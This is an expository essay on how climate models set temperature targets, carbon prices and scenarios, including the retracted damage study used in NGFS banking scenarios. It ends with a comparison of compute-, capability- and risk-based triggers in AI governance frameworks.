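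Stern and colleagues argue that models this sensitive to their inputs are of little use for choosing a target, even when they support the Paris limits. They seem right about a choice between 2 and 2.5°C, since an economist can defend inputs that lead to either. But a target can miss the optimum and still bring most of the benefit. In DICE-2023, the optimal policy allows 2.6°C of warming and adds $119.7 trillion to the present value of the world's consumption, compared with current policies. Keeping warming below 2°C adds $107.3 trillion, or about 90 percent as much. The difference is 0.2 percent of the model's total consumption. Even on DICE's assumptions, then, a 2°C limit would be a much smaller mistake than continuing with current policies.

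Barrage and Nordhaus call the 1.5°C limit infeasible because emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years. This is partly due to their assumptions, which do not let warming exceed the limit even temporarily and allow no net removal of carbon dioxide from the air until after 2120. Many of the process-based model runs that reach the 1.5°C target allow both temporary overshoot and earlier net removal.

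### Working backward from the limit

Once governments had chosen a temperature limit, modelers could work out what it would take to meet that limit. They first convert the temperature into a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit. This is possible because warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions. In 2021 the IPCC estimated the budget from the start of 2020 at 500 billion tons for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, and 1,150 billion tons for a two-in-three chance of staying within 2°C. Modelers then enter the budget into a process-based model as a cap on emissions.

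The results include a date for net zero, the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit. This date can be roughly estimated by hand. Emissions in 2020 were about 40 billion tons. If they fall to zero in a straight line, total emissions equal half of 40 billion tons times the number of years. The 1.5°C budget then lasts 25 years, until 2045, and the 2°C budget lasts until about 2077. The IPCC's pathways reach net zero in the early 2050s for 1.5°C and the early 2070s for 2°C. The 1.5°C pathways can reach it later than the straight line does because their steepest cuts come in the first decade. Actual emissions have not fallen, so people had used nearly half of the 1.5°C budget by the end of 2025.

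The models did influence policy at this stage. Governments chose the temperature limit themselves, but the net-zero dates in their laws and pledges follow model pathways closely. By late 2021, countries with net-zero targets produced about 90 percent of the world's emissions, according to figures that Stern and colleagues cite.

### Removing the carbon later

In many pathways, emissions exceed the carbon budget and people remove the excess carbon dioxide from the air later. Hänsel and colleagues report that most of the pathways below 2°C in the IPCC's 2014 and 2018 reports have net negative emissions in the second half of the century, meaning that people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. In the pathways that meet 1.5°C in 2100, median net removal that year is 12 billion tons. Modelers relied heavily on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, in which farmers grow plants that absorb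 carbon, a power station burns them, and its operator captures the carbon dioxide and stores it underground. People currently remove about 2 billion tons a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests.

Assuming that carbon dioxide will be removed from the air later can keep a target within reach long after emissions cuts alone would be too late. Suppose emissions fall in a straight line from 40 billion tons a year in 2020 to zero in 2060. They total 800 billion tons, which exceeds the 1.5°C budget by 300 billion. The target still looks achievable if people remove 7.5 billion tons a year from 2060 to 2100. Starting the cuts a year later adds 40 billion tons to the total, which requires removing another billion tons a year.

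Discounting makes removing carbon dioxide in the distant future look cheap. If removing a ton in 2080 costs $300, the present value of that cost in 2030 is about $26 at a discount rate of 5 percent. A model that minimizes total cost will then exclude any cut in 2030 that costs more than $26 a ton and include the later removal instead. At 2 percent, the present value is $111, so many more early cuts are worth making. In 2019, Johannes Emmerling and colleagues found that lowering the rate from 5 to 2 percent reduced the temporary overshoot of the carbon budget from 46 percent of the budget to 16 percent.

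Process-based models usually omit climate harm, which also encourages delay. If a target applies only in 2100, a model without a damage function attaches no cost to the hotter decades before then. When van der Wijst and colleagues counted the harm in every year, using their middle estimate of damages, emissions fell earlier, and none of the three models used net negative emissions to reach its optimum of about 1.9°C.

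In 2016, climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called relying on future carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble." If the technology fails, or needs more land than farmers can spare, later generations, rather than the people who postponed emissions cuts, will have to live with the warming. Critics also worry that pathways that rely heavily on removal give politicians an excuse to delay those cuts.

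Defenders of the pathways reply that the pathways are not forecasts, and that the world needs some removal anyway to offset emissions that are very hard to eliminate, such as those from cattle and long flights. The IPCC's 2018 report also included a 1.5°C pathway without bioenergy with carbon capture. It relied on forests and on cutting the world's energy use by about a third between 2010 and 2050, which may be just as hard to achieve. In 2019 Joeri Rogelj and colleagues proposed designing pathways around the peak temperature instead of the temperature in 2100, so that modelers have to choose openly how much removal happens later.

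The critics have the better case against large carbon removals that appear only because a model discounts their cost and leaves out the harm done before the carbon is removed. Their argument is weaker against the smaller removals needed to reach net zero. The optimal temperature does not depend much on removal. When Hänsel and colleagues allowed net removal from 2050, on top of their other changes, the optimal temperature in their main runs fell by less than 0.1°C.

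### Prices derived from a target

A government with an emissions target can also calculate a carbon price from it. Suppose a country emits 100 million tons a year and has to cut that to 60 million. Insulating buildings would save 15 million tons at £20 a ton, heat pumps another 15 million at £70, and carbon capture at cement works 10 million at £120. The country needs all three measures, so the target-consistent price is £120 a ton, the cost of the most expensive one. If the target were 50 million tons and the next measure cost £200 a ton, the price would be £200. Officials can then use this price to judge a new road or a building standard, and they will approve measures cheap enough to be part of a plan that meets the target.

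Britain adopted this method in 2009. Two years earlier, the government had set a value of about £25 a ton based on the damage estimates in the *Stern Review*. But in 2008 Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which required an 80 percent cut in emissions by 2050. A price based on damage was very uncertain, and it could have led officials to reject measures needed to meet that target. The new values for emissions outside the European Union's carbon market were £60 a ton in 2020, £70 in 2030 and £200 in 2050, plus or minus 50 percent. For emissions inside the market, officials used the expected permit price for the years until 2030.

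In 2019 Parliament changed the target to net zero by 2050. In 2021 the government published values of £280 a ton for 2030 and £378 for 2050, again with a range of 50 percent either way. The 2030 value had quadrupled since 2009, or more than tripled after inflation. The stricter target was a major reason for the increase, and the government did not use new evidence about climate damage in the calculation.

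Noah Kaufman and colleagues proposed a version for the United States in 2020, which they called "near-term to net zero". The government first chooses a date for net zero and a path of emissions leading to it, such as a straight line. Analysts then use a detailed energy model to find the carbon price that keeps emissions on the path for roughly the next decade, accounting for other policies such as subsidies and efficiency standards. The government revises the price regularly as costs and technologies change. Analysts don't have to guess what it will cost to eliminate the last emissions in 2050, because they set prices only for years in which they know most of the available technologies.

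With this method, the carbon price for 2025 was $32 a ton for net zero in 2060, $52 for 2050 and $93 for 2040. Varying other assumptions, mainly about oil prices and additional policies, changed the price for the 2050 date to between $34 and $64. The choice of date therefore affected the price more than the uncertainties Kaufman and his coauthors tested did.

### Does the target hide the costs and benefits?

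Stern and colleagues defend what they call a guardrail approach, in which governments first ask what they must do to avoid the most extreme harm, then check whether they can do it at an acceptable cost. They think this suits a problem in which nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. Cost-benefit models mostly examine how much people today should give up for later generations, but Stern and colleagues think governments are mainly worried about catastrophe. They also reject the idea that the right carbon price is enough. New power grids and city layouts require planning, and inventors of clean technology often cannot capture the full value of what they invent, so governments also need investment programs and regulations.

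Critics object that a target-consistent price moves the comparison of costs and benefits to an earlier stage and makes it harder to see. In Kaufman's calculation, choosing net zero in 2050 instead of 2060 raises the price from $32 to $52, but the method does not show whether the faster cuts are worth the extra cost. Partly for this reason, Joseph Aldy and three other economists argued in 2021 that US policy should keep using the social cost of carbon.

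Economists can use DICE-2023 to estimate how much harm a temperature limit implies. Barrage and Nordhaus explain that a strict 2°C limit has the same effect as a damage function that turns sharply upward at 2°C. Adding the limit raises the social cost of carbon for 2020 from $50 to $75 a ton. A government that prefers the 2°C policy is therefore acting as though each ton emitted did about $25 more harm than the ordinary damage function implies.

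The guardrail approach also requires a judgment about costs and benefits. Stern and colleagues say that governments consider costs when they choose a limit, and that the Paris limits are almost certainly achievable at an acceptable cost. Barrage and Nordhaus consider 1.5°C infeasible. Their disagreement is about costs and benefits, even though Stern and colleagues do not calculate an optimum.

Supporters of target-based prices can fairly answer the charge of concealment by pointing out that the social cost of carbon also contains choices few members of the public see, such as the exponent in a damage function or the value of η. Voters can understand a temperature limit or a net-zero date, and legislators can debate it in public. Analysts can also check ten-year cost estimates for heat pumps and wind farms much sooner than estimates of the harm in 2150.

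This reply is strongest where a legislature has made the choice. In Britain, an official who used a damage-based price would reopen a question that Parliament had settled. The United States has no national emissions target in law, so a federal agency would have to derive its price from a president's pledge, which the next president could drop. The price would also not satisfy the Ninth Circuit's 2008 reasoning, because the judges wanted a value for the benefit of cutting emissions, and a target-consistent price measures the cost. Britain's prices have a firmer basis, but they still depend on politics. In October 2025 the opposition Conservative Party promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, and repeal would remove the target that officials use to calculate the prices.

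## Does presenting results as scenarios solve the problem?

Officials can set a target-consistent price without estimating the harm of warming, but analysts still have to project population, incomes and the mix of fuels. Nobody can reliably forecast these as far ahead as 2100. Since 2000, the modelers who supply the IPCC have therefore described several futures, called scenarios, and declined to say how likely each one is. Because the modelers made no prediction, critics cannot fairly accuse them of a wrong one if emissions follow some other path.

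### From one expected future to forty possible ones

In early climate assessments, one scenario served as the expected future. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, named one scenario "Business-as-Usual" and gave a best estimate of about 0.3°C of warming per decade under it. Two years later the panel published six scenarios, but many researchers used only one, IS92a, and treated it as the likely outcome.

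In 2000 the IPCC replaced these with its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) describe in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* how the SRES modelers ran six computer models with widely varying assumptions and produced 40 scenarios. The modelers argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios, and that only the full range gave a fair picture of the uncertainty. Climate scientists used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

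An engineer who has to choose the height of a sea wall cannot build for both ends of that range. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in 2001 that people in this position would supply the missing probabilities themselves. As IPCC (2007) summarizes the argument, experts should assign them instead, because they have established techniques for controlling the biases in such judgments and most decision-makers do not.

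Arnulf Grubler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on SRES, replied within weeks in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wrote that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Their argument depends on a difference between climate sensitivity and future emissions. Climate sensitivity has some true value, which scientists can narrow down by comparing models with temperature records. But emissions in 2080 depend on choices that people have not yet made, and some will make them after reading the projections.

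Lempert and colleagues, including Nakicenovic, call this condition deep uncertainty, meaning that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or the values by which to rank the results. Past data help less than usual, since the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. They also warn that officials tend to believe whichever expert probabilities fit their own priorities, and that people tend to mistake a probability curve for a measurement.

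Schneider's prediction came true in 2010, when the US working group on the social cost of carbon gave its five emissions paths equal weight. This in effect set the probability of no new climate policy at 80 percent, although nobody had arrived at that figure by studying the question.

Grubler and Nakicenovic had good reason to doubt that anyone could produce reliable odds. But Schneider was right that users who need an average will pick their own weights if experts don't provide them, because an average requires weights.

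### Testing the policy instead of predicting the future

Some decisions do not require averaging across scenarios. Lempert and colleagues contrast two approaches. In the usual one, which they call predict-then-act, analysts agree on probabilities and then look for the policy with the best expected result. In the other, analysts start with a policy, run it through thousands of scenarios, and look for conditions common to those where it does badly. Officials can then add a safeguard against those conditions or accept the risk.

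An invented example shows why officials may not need an exact probability to choose a policy. Suppose fast emissions cuts cost a country 3 percent of its income whatever happens. Slow cuts cost 1 percent if climate damage is mild, but 11 percent, including the damage, if it is severe. The slow policy has the lower expected cost only if the chance of severe damage is below 20 percent. Officials who disagree about whether that chance is 30 or 60 percent can still agree on the fast policy.

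Robert Lempert and Michael Schlesinger compared strategies that differed in how fast emissions fall at first and in which warning signs would lead governments to change course. They found that the best choice depended mainly on the probabilities of large climate damage and of a highly variable climate. The other uncertainties they tried made little difference.

The result depends on which cases the analysts include, as it does in the search for the smallest maximum regret, and Lempert and colleagues advise reviewers to ask which plausible cases are missing. The method also needs a specific decision to test. Farmers, insurers, city planners and climate scientists all use the IPCC's scenarios, so the panel has no single policy to test and its modelers kept publishing a short list of futures.

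### How the later pathways combine

The SRES modelers worked from society to emissions to climate, so climate scientists couldn't start until the economic work was done. For the IPCC's fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, researchers instead started by choosing four levels of extra heat that greenhouse gases and other pollutants would trap by 2100, measured in watts per square meter. They built a representative concentration pathway (RCP) for each level, from RCP2.6 with the least extra heat to RCP8.5 with the most, and climate scientists could begin their simulations from these right away.

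Other researchers meanwhile wrote five shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), which are storylines with matching figures for population, income and technology. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) gives their short titles as "sustainability" (SSP1), "middle of the road" (SSP2), "regional rivalry" (SSP3), "inequality" (SSP4) and "fossil-fuelled development" (SSP5).

To combine the two, a modeler enters the population and income of one storyline into a process-based model and tightens climate policy until the extra heat in 2100 matches the chosen level. SSP1-2.6, for example, combines the society of SSP1 with 2.6 watts per square meter of extra heat. Holding the heat to that level is much easier in SSP1, where people already use energy sparingly, than in SSP5, where energy demand is high.

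Separating the two also lets researchers ask how much of the harm from warming depends on the society it affects. Someone studying deaths from heat can pair a climate simulation of 3°C of warming first with the wealthy population of SSP5, where most people can afford air conditioning, and then with the poorer and more divided world of SSP3. The temperatures are the same, so any difference in deaths comes from the social assumptions.

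Like most runs of process-based models, all of these pathways leave out climate harm. Modelers omit it because other researchers use the finished climate simulations to calculate the harm, and including it twice would cause confusion. As a result, people in SSP5-8.5 keep getting richer through more than 4°C of warming, with no losses from that warming. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its scenarios are plausible only if climate harm is ignored, and that this assumption matters most for the scenarios with the most warming.

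### RCP8.5

RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5 require an enormous expansion of coal. In SSP5-8.5, annual emissions reach about 126 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2100, roughly three times the present level. The modelers meant these pathways as a high case. But many scientists and journalists began calling RCP8.5 "Business-as-Usual" because, like the older scenario of that name, it assumed no climate policy. Climate modelers also had reason to favor it, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variations in the weather.

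Many studies described the effects of RCP8.5 as what would happen unless governments acted. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether people would ever burn as much coal as the pathway assumed. In 2020, the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting it as business as usual.

The newest set of scenarios has none with emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5. An international group of modelers published the set's design in April 2026 for use in the IPCC's next assessment, and the emissions data followed on September 1. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that emissions that high "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions. They also dropped scenarios without any climate policy. The table shows the seven new scenarios and the warming that Hausfather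 calculated for each with a simple climate model. The ranges cover 90 percent of the model's runs.

| Scenario | Emissions | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| High | as high as plausible, with climate policies rolled back | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-low | high at first, net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium-to-low | medium until 2040, net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
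| Low | enough cuts to stay likely below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | later cuts, then large removals | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | as little overshoot of 1.5°C as plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

In the three previous generations of scenarios, the highest one led to between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming. President Trump responded to the change by posting that a United Nations committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" (quoted in Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026, *On the death of RCP8.5*). *RCP8.5*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group, argues that the pathway misinformed many costly regulations.

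Trump's version is wrong on two points. The pathway's developers had not offered it as a forecast, and the new set that retired it comes from a research project, not the IPCC. CEI's complaint doesn't fit the best-known American number, the social cost of carbon. The 2010 working group used other pathways, and EPA based its $190 estimate on projections with probabilities attached. The complaint applies more strongly to research on the effects of warming, where RCP8.5 was common and authors often let readers assume that it was the world's current course.

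Climate scientists also disagree that policy and cheap solar power explain the whole gap between SSP5-8.5 and the path of current policies, which is about 1.7°C of warming in 2100. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of it to real progress in reducing emissions, and the rest to the old pathway never having been very likely. If that is right, readers who took SSP5-8.5 for the expected future were overestimating future warming by about a degree, and the missing probabilities were a large part of the reason. A statement in 2011 that emissions would most likely stay far below RCP8.5 would have been hard to overlook.

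The modelers of 2026 again give no probabilities. They write that existing attempts to assign them require judgments that researchers do not widely share, and they leave the question to others. Three of the seven scenarios stay below 2°C because the modelers wanted to explore the Paris limits in detail, not to indicate how likely that outcome is. A user who treats the seven as equally likely will conclude, without basis, that the world has a 43 percent chance of staying below 2°C. Van Vuuren and colleagues also warn against reading the medium scenario as the most likely, though many users probably will, because it continues current policies and lies between the others.

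They still rely partly on likelihood, because they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood of occurring. They also describe plausibility as a subjective judgment that changes over time. Calling SSP5-8.5 implausible is therefore a rough probability estimate, made by a committee after several rounds of outside review. The estimate is useful, but it came about fifteen years after RCP8.5.

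The temperatures associated with the retired pathway are still possible. In the medium scenario, the chance of more than 4°C of warming is about 3 percent by 2100 and 25 percent by 2150, because the climate may be more sensitive than scientists expect. An insurer can still test its business against a 4°C world, but it should no longer attribute that warming to a century of coal use.

### A new damage function for central banks

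Banks have been among the heaviest users of climate scenarios. A bank that makes thirty-year loans to farmers, power companies or coastal homeowners wants to know how warming or a sudden carbon tax would affect the borrowers' ability to repay. bne IntelliNews (2026) reports that banks and insurers used the old high-emissions scenarios as their stress case. Many also use scenarios made for them by the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), which central banks and financial supervisors launched in December 2017. The network now has 147 members.

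The network uses three process-based models to calculate energy use, carbon prices and emissions for each scenario. A damage function estimates the losses from warming, and NiGEM, a model of national economies, calculates the resulting effects on economic growth. In "Net Zero 2050", governments act immediately and warming returns to 1.5°C by 2100. In "Fragmented World", they act late and unevenly, and warming reaches about 2.4°C. In "Current Policies", they adopt no new policies, and warming reaches about 3°C.

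Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists supervisors that have built stress tests on the NGFS scenarios. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada used the second edition, the Monetary Authority of Singapore the third, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Bank of Japan the fourth.

For the fifth edition, in November 2024, the network replaced its damage function. The old one, by Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz, used only average temperature. The new one came from a study that Wenz published in *Nature* that April with Maximilian Kotz and Anders Levermann, all of them at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). They compared economic growth with weather in more than 1,600 regions over about forty years. Besides average temperature, they considered temperature variability, total rainfall, the number of rainy days, and the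 amount of rain that fell in extreme downpours. They also allowed for a bad year reducing growth for up to ten years afterward, which put their function between those in which the economy recovers at once and those in which it never does.

"The economic commitment of climate change" concluded that by 2049 the world's income would be 19 percent lower than without climate change (likely range 11 to 29 percent), a loss of $38 trillion a year. Governments could do little to prevent this loss, because warming over the next quarter-century is nearly the same on every emissions path.

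The change greatly increased the losses in the banks' scenarios. NGFS (2024) put the loss of world output in 2050 at 7 percent in Net Zero 2050 and 15 percent in Current Policies, up from 2 and 5 percent in the previous edition. These losses are relative to an imaginary world without climate change, so the economy still grows in every scenario.

The increase would have been greater if NGFS had not also switched from pessimistic to middle values for warming and damage. It had used pessimistic values in earlier editions because it thought the old function probably understated the losses. NGFS warned users about the wide range of uncertainty and about what the estimates left out, including tipping points, migration and long-term adaptation. But users had no way to know that the new function's data contained an error.

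### One country's data

*Nature* published two critiques in August 2025, sixteen months after the study and nine months after the network had adopted it. Solomon Hsiang, who had worked with Burke on the earlier study that found permanent damage to growth, co-wrote the first, which concerned Uzbekistan, so it did not come from people inclined to play down climate losses.

The Potsdam researchers had projected that warming would reduce world output by 62 percent by 2100 on the RCP8.5 pathway. The critics noted that this was about three times the loss found in similar earlier studies (Retraction Watch, 2025). They also found anomalies in the economic data for Uzbekistan. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 fell to 23 percent, close to the earlier results.

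Uzbekistan produces about a thousandth of the world's output, but it had this much influence because of how researchers fit an equation to data. The usual method minimizes the sum of the squared errors, so an error of 50 percentage points counts 625 times as much as an error of 2 points. If a mistake in the records makes a region's output appear to collapse and recover, the method changes the whole equation to account for it, and the researchers then apply that equation to every region in the world.

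The second critique came from Christof Schötz, of the Technical University of Munich and PIK itself. He argued that the study had understated its uncertainty, and that after a proper correction its results were no longer statistically significant. The uncertainty is larger because neighboring regions share weather, trade and governments. A drought that hits ten provinces of one country is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. If, for illustration, 1,600 regions contained only as much independent information as 100, the true margin of error would be four times the one calculated by treating every region as separate.

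The Potsdam researchers broadly accepted the criticism. They corrected the economic data and changed their method, and their estimate of the mid-century loss fell from 19 percent to 17 percent, with a range of 6 to 31 percent. They told Retraction Watch that the revision had not significantly altered their central estimates.

Uzbekistan accounted for nearly two-thirds of the loss in the critics' calculation, yet the authors' headline figure dropped by only two points after the correction. The critics removed the country and looked at 2100, while the authors repaired the data, changed the method and reported losses for mid-century. Because the authors made both changes together, the small drop doesn't show that the bad data hardly mattered. The new method may have pushed the estimate back up. The wider range is more informative. Its lower end is about half what it was, so the corrected study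 is compatible with a much milder loss than the original was.

Schötz said the revision had not resolved his objection, because it accounted for similarities between nearby regions but not between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors answered that such links weaken with distance, and pointed out that the revised version had not yet been peer-reviewed. *Nature* retracted the study on December 3, 2025. All three authors agreed to the retraction and, according to the notice, acknowledged that the changes were too substantial for a correction. They plan to submit the new version for review.

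### What "not forecasts" covers

After the critiques appeared, the network posted a notice, NGFS (2024), on the page for the fifth edition, telling users that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". The authors were assessing their own work, which no outside expert had reviewed. A fuller notice, NGFS (2025), followed in November and listed the affected figures, which include every NiGEM result that counts gradual climate damage and the one set of REMIND-MAgPIE runs in which damage feeds back into the economy. Carbon prices and emissions from the ordinary runs did not depend on the study.

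On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) said that its scenarios "are not forecasts" but tools for illustrating plausible pathways. It did not withdraw or replace the damage figures. It told users to keep the retraction in mind and repeated that neither the network nor its members were liable for any use of the scenarios.

The description "not forecasts" fits only the first part of a scenario, the assumption about policy. The network never claimed that governments would keep their current policies, so it would not be wrong if they tightened them next year. The second part is a conditional forecast that, if the world followed current policies, output in 2050 would be 15 percent lower than without climate change. If governments do keep those policies and the loss is 4 percent, the forecast was wrong.

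The distinction matters because a bank uses the second half, the estimate of lost output. Suppose a bank expects each percentage point of lost output to cost it $20 million in unpaid loans. Under Current Policies, its losses in 2050 would be $100 million using the fourth edition and $300 million using the fifth, although the story about governments and their policies is the same in both. Even a risk manager who understood that the scenario was only one possible future would have had the wrong reason for setting aside the additional $200 million.

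The scenario format kept some results usable. A bank comparing scenarios would have ranked them much the same in both editions, because the loss under Current Policies was a little more than twice the loss under Net Zero 2050 in each. Anyone who needed only the carbon prices could keep using them. Because the network had kept its models separate, it could also tell users within a paragraph which numbers to distrust.

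The way supervisors used the scenarios did more to limit the consequences than the disclaimer did. All the stress tests on the consultancy's list used editions that predated the retracted function, and several were exploratory. The Bank of England, for example, said in advance that it would not use its 2021 exercise to set banks' capital requirements. A supervisor that had tied capital requirements to the fifth edition would have had to decide in December 2025 whether to release that capital.

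Speed was part of the problem. The network took up the study seven months after publication, and the first published critiques took more than twice as long to appear. The network revises its long-term scenarios every two years, so a mistake in one edition can remain in use until the next. The modeling teams also overlap. PreventionWeb's *Newly published climate scenarios for the financial system* notes that PIK, where the damage function's authors work, supplied updated versions of the REMIND and MAgPIE models for the same edition. This overlap is no sign of bad faith, and one of the study's two published critiques came from within PIK, but it does mean that an outside reviewer would have been useful before the function went to 147 central banks and supervisors.

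The network has since set up an independent scientific advisory committee to help with future editions. NGFS promised a new method for estimating damage in its sixth edition, due at the end of 2026. In July it named stronger expertise on scenarios as one of three priorities in its strategy for 2026 and 2027. By late October the new edition had not appeared on NGFS's list of publications. PIK's *NGFS VI* gives December 31, 2026, as the end date of the institute's work on the edition.

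## What are AI risk triggers based on now, and what would a simulation of social harm add?

The NGFS gave banks an estimate of how much warming would reduce economic output. AI developers have no comparable estimate of harm to society on which to base a risk trigger. A risk trigger is a level at which developers or a regulator must restrict a system, pause it or add safeguards.

### Computing power, capability and estimated risk

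The easiest trigger to use is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. A company can calculate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties, such as risk assessment, on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 (10 trillion trillion) operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations, so the count is only a rough guide to danger. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), and most agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

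A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached one. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it was the first model to meet the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The designation requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework that contains this threshold, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

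In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had four thresholds, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). One covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers help with new and far deadlier ones. The third covers AI systems that an organization relies on so heavily that they could sabotage it with catastrophic results. The fourth covers the automation of research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress or expects that it will.

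Reaching one of these levels does not automatically stop Anthropic. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did. In February 2026 it separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some situations, for example if Anthropic clearly leads the field and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, thought it better to admit such limits than to keep promises a company would not follow in practice. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* warns that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

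Capability thresholds require judgment too. In February, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). The company also revises its rules often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is the ninth version in less than three years.

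A risk threshold depends on the estimated probability and size of harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This definition specifies the size of the harm but not a probability. Large developers choose their own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose such a risk, and must publish them.

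The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that follow it are expected to model how harm could occur and estimate its probability and severity, in numbers or words. But they are expected to define their risk tiers by capability, and can choose whether to add risk estimates to those definitions.

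So far, AI companies mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. The section headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rate the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as "low" and some worse possibilities as "very unlikely". A regulator with an annual risk limit of 1 in 10,000 could not tell from these words whether a model was within it.

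### Why mass persuasion fits badly

A capability test is a good guide to risk when a few users are enough to cause a disaster, for example if a model can teach an undergraduate to make a dangerous virus.

The harm from mass persuasion depends as much on how many people a model reaches as on how persuasive it is. Suppose one model shifts the opinions of 1,000 users by 10 points each on a 100-point scale, and another shifts the opinions of 100 million users by half a point each. A test of persuasive skill would flag the first model, although the second causes 5,000 times as much total change. The harm also builds up through many small effects, with no single event that an investigator could trace to the model.

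In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue that capability categories leave out harms such as large-scale discrimination and the decay of democratic norms. Their first draft, from November 2024, defined intolerable misuse by capability. After workshops with outside experts, they broadened the definition to include the cumulative effects of AI systems in important areas of life.

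Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their frameworks. OpenAI tracked it from 2023 but dropped it in April 2025. Its revised framework was meant for severe harms that are measurable, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible, and OpenAI chose to address political manipulation through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. Anthropic likewise leaves such harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. The August risk report lists two changes to Anthropic's thresholds, neither of which adds persuasion. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. The EU code requires companies to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. California's definition mostly excludes it, because a slow shift in opinion is not a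 single incident and rarely destroys property.

It is reasonable to leave persuasion out, because a model that is good at persuading patients to stop smoking has the same skill as one that spreads lies about an election, and a trigger based on the skill alone would restrict both. But if no trigger covers persuasion, a developer has no preset level at which it must act, however many people its model misleads.

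### The case for estimating risk directly

Risk thresholds would in principle solve this problem, because they concern the harm itself. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued that every capability threshold rests on an unstated judgment about how much danger is acceptable. Stating that judgment as a probability of harm, they argued, opens it to debate and lets a company treat different dangers consistently. But they considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide individual cases, so they recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

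Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want risk estimates to play a larger part, because a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace its result. A score leaves out, for example, who would misuse the ability and how well the victims could defend themselves. Under their proposal, developers would first set out the steps from a dangerous ability to an actual harm, then estimate the probability and severity of each path. Independent experts would check the work, and regulators would compare the result with a preset tolerance level. This resembles practice in the nuclear industry, but engineers there know how each part of a reactor works, while AI developers only partly understand why their models behave as they do.

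The experts in the 2024 survey supported the principle more than they supported applying it strictly. They rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A developer should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a problem | 1.23 |
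| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a system | 1.22 |
| A system that exceeds a risk threshold may not be released | 0.00 |

The last row describes a true trigger, and the experts were neutral about it on average. Schuett and colleagues think this is mainly because risk estimates are poor. One participant in a public consultation held alongside the survey wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

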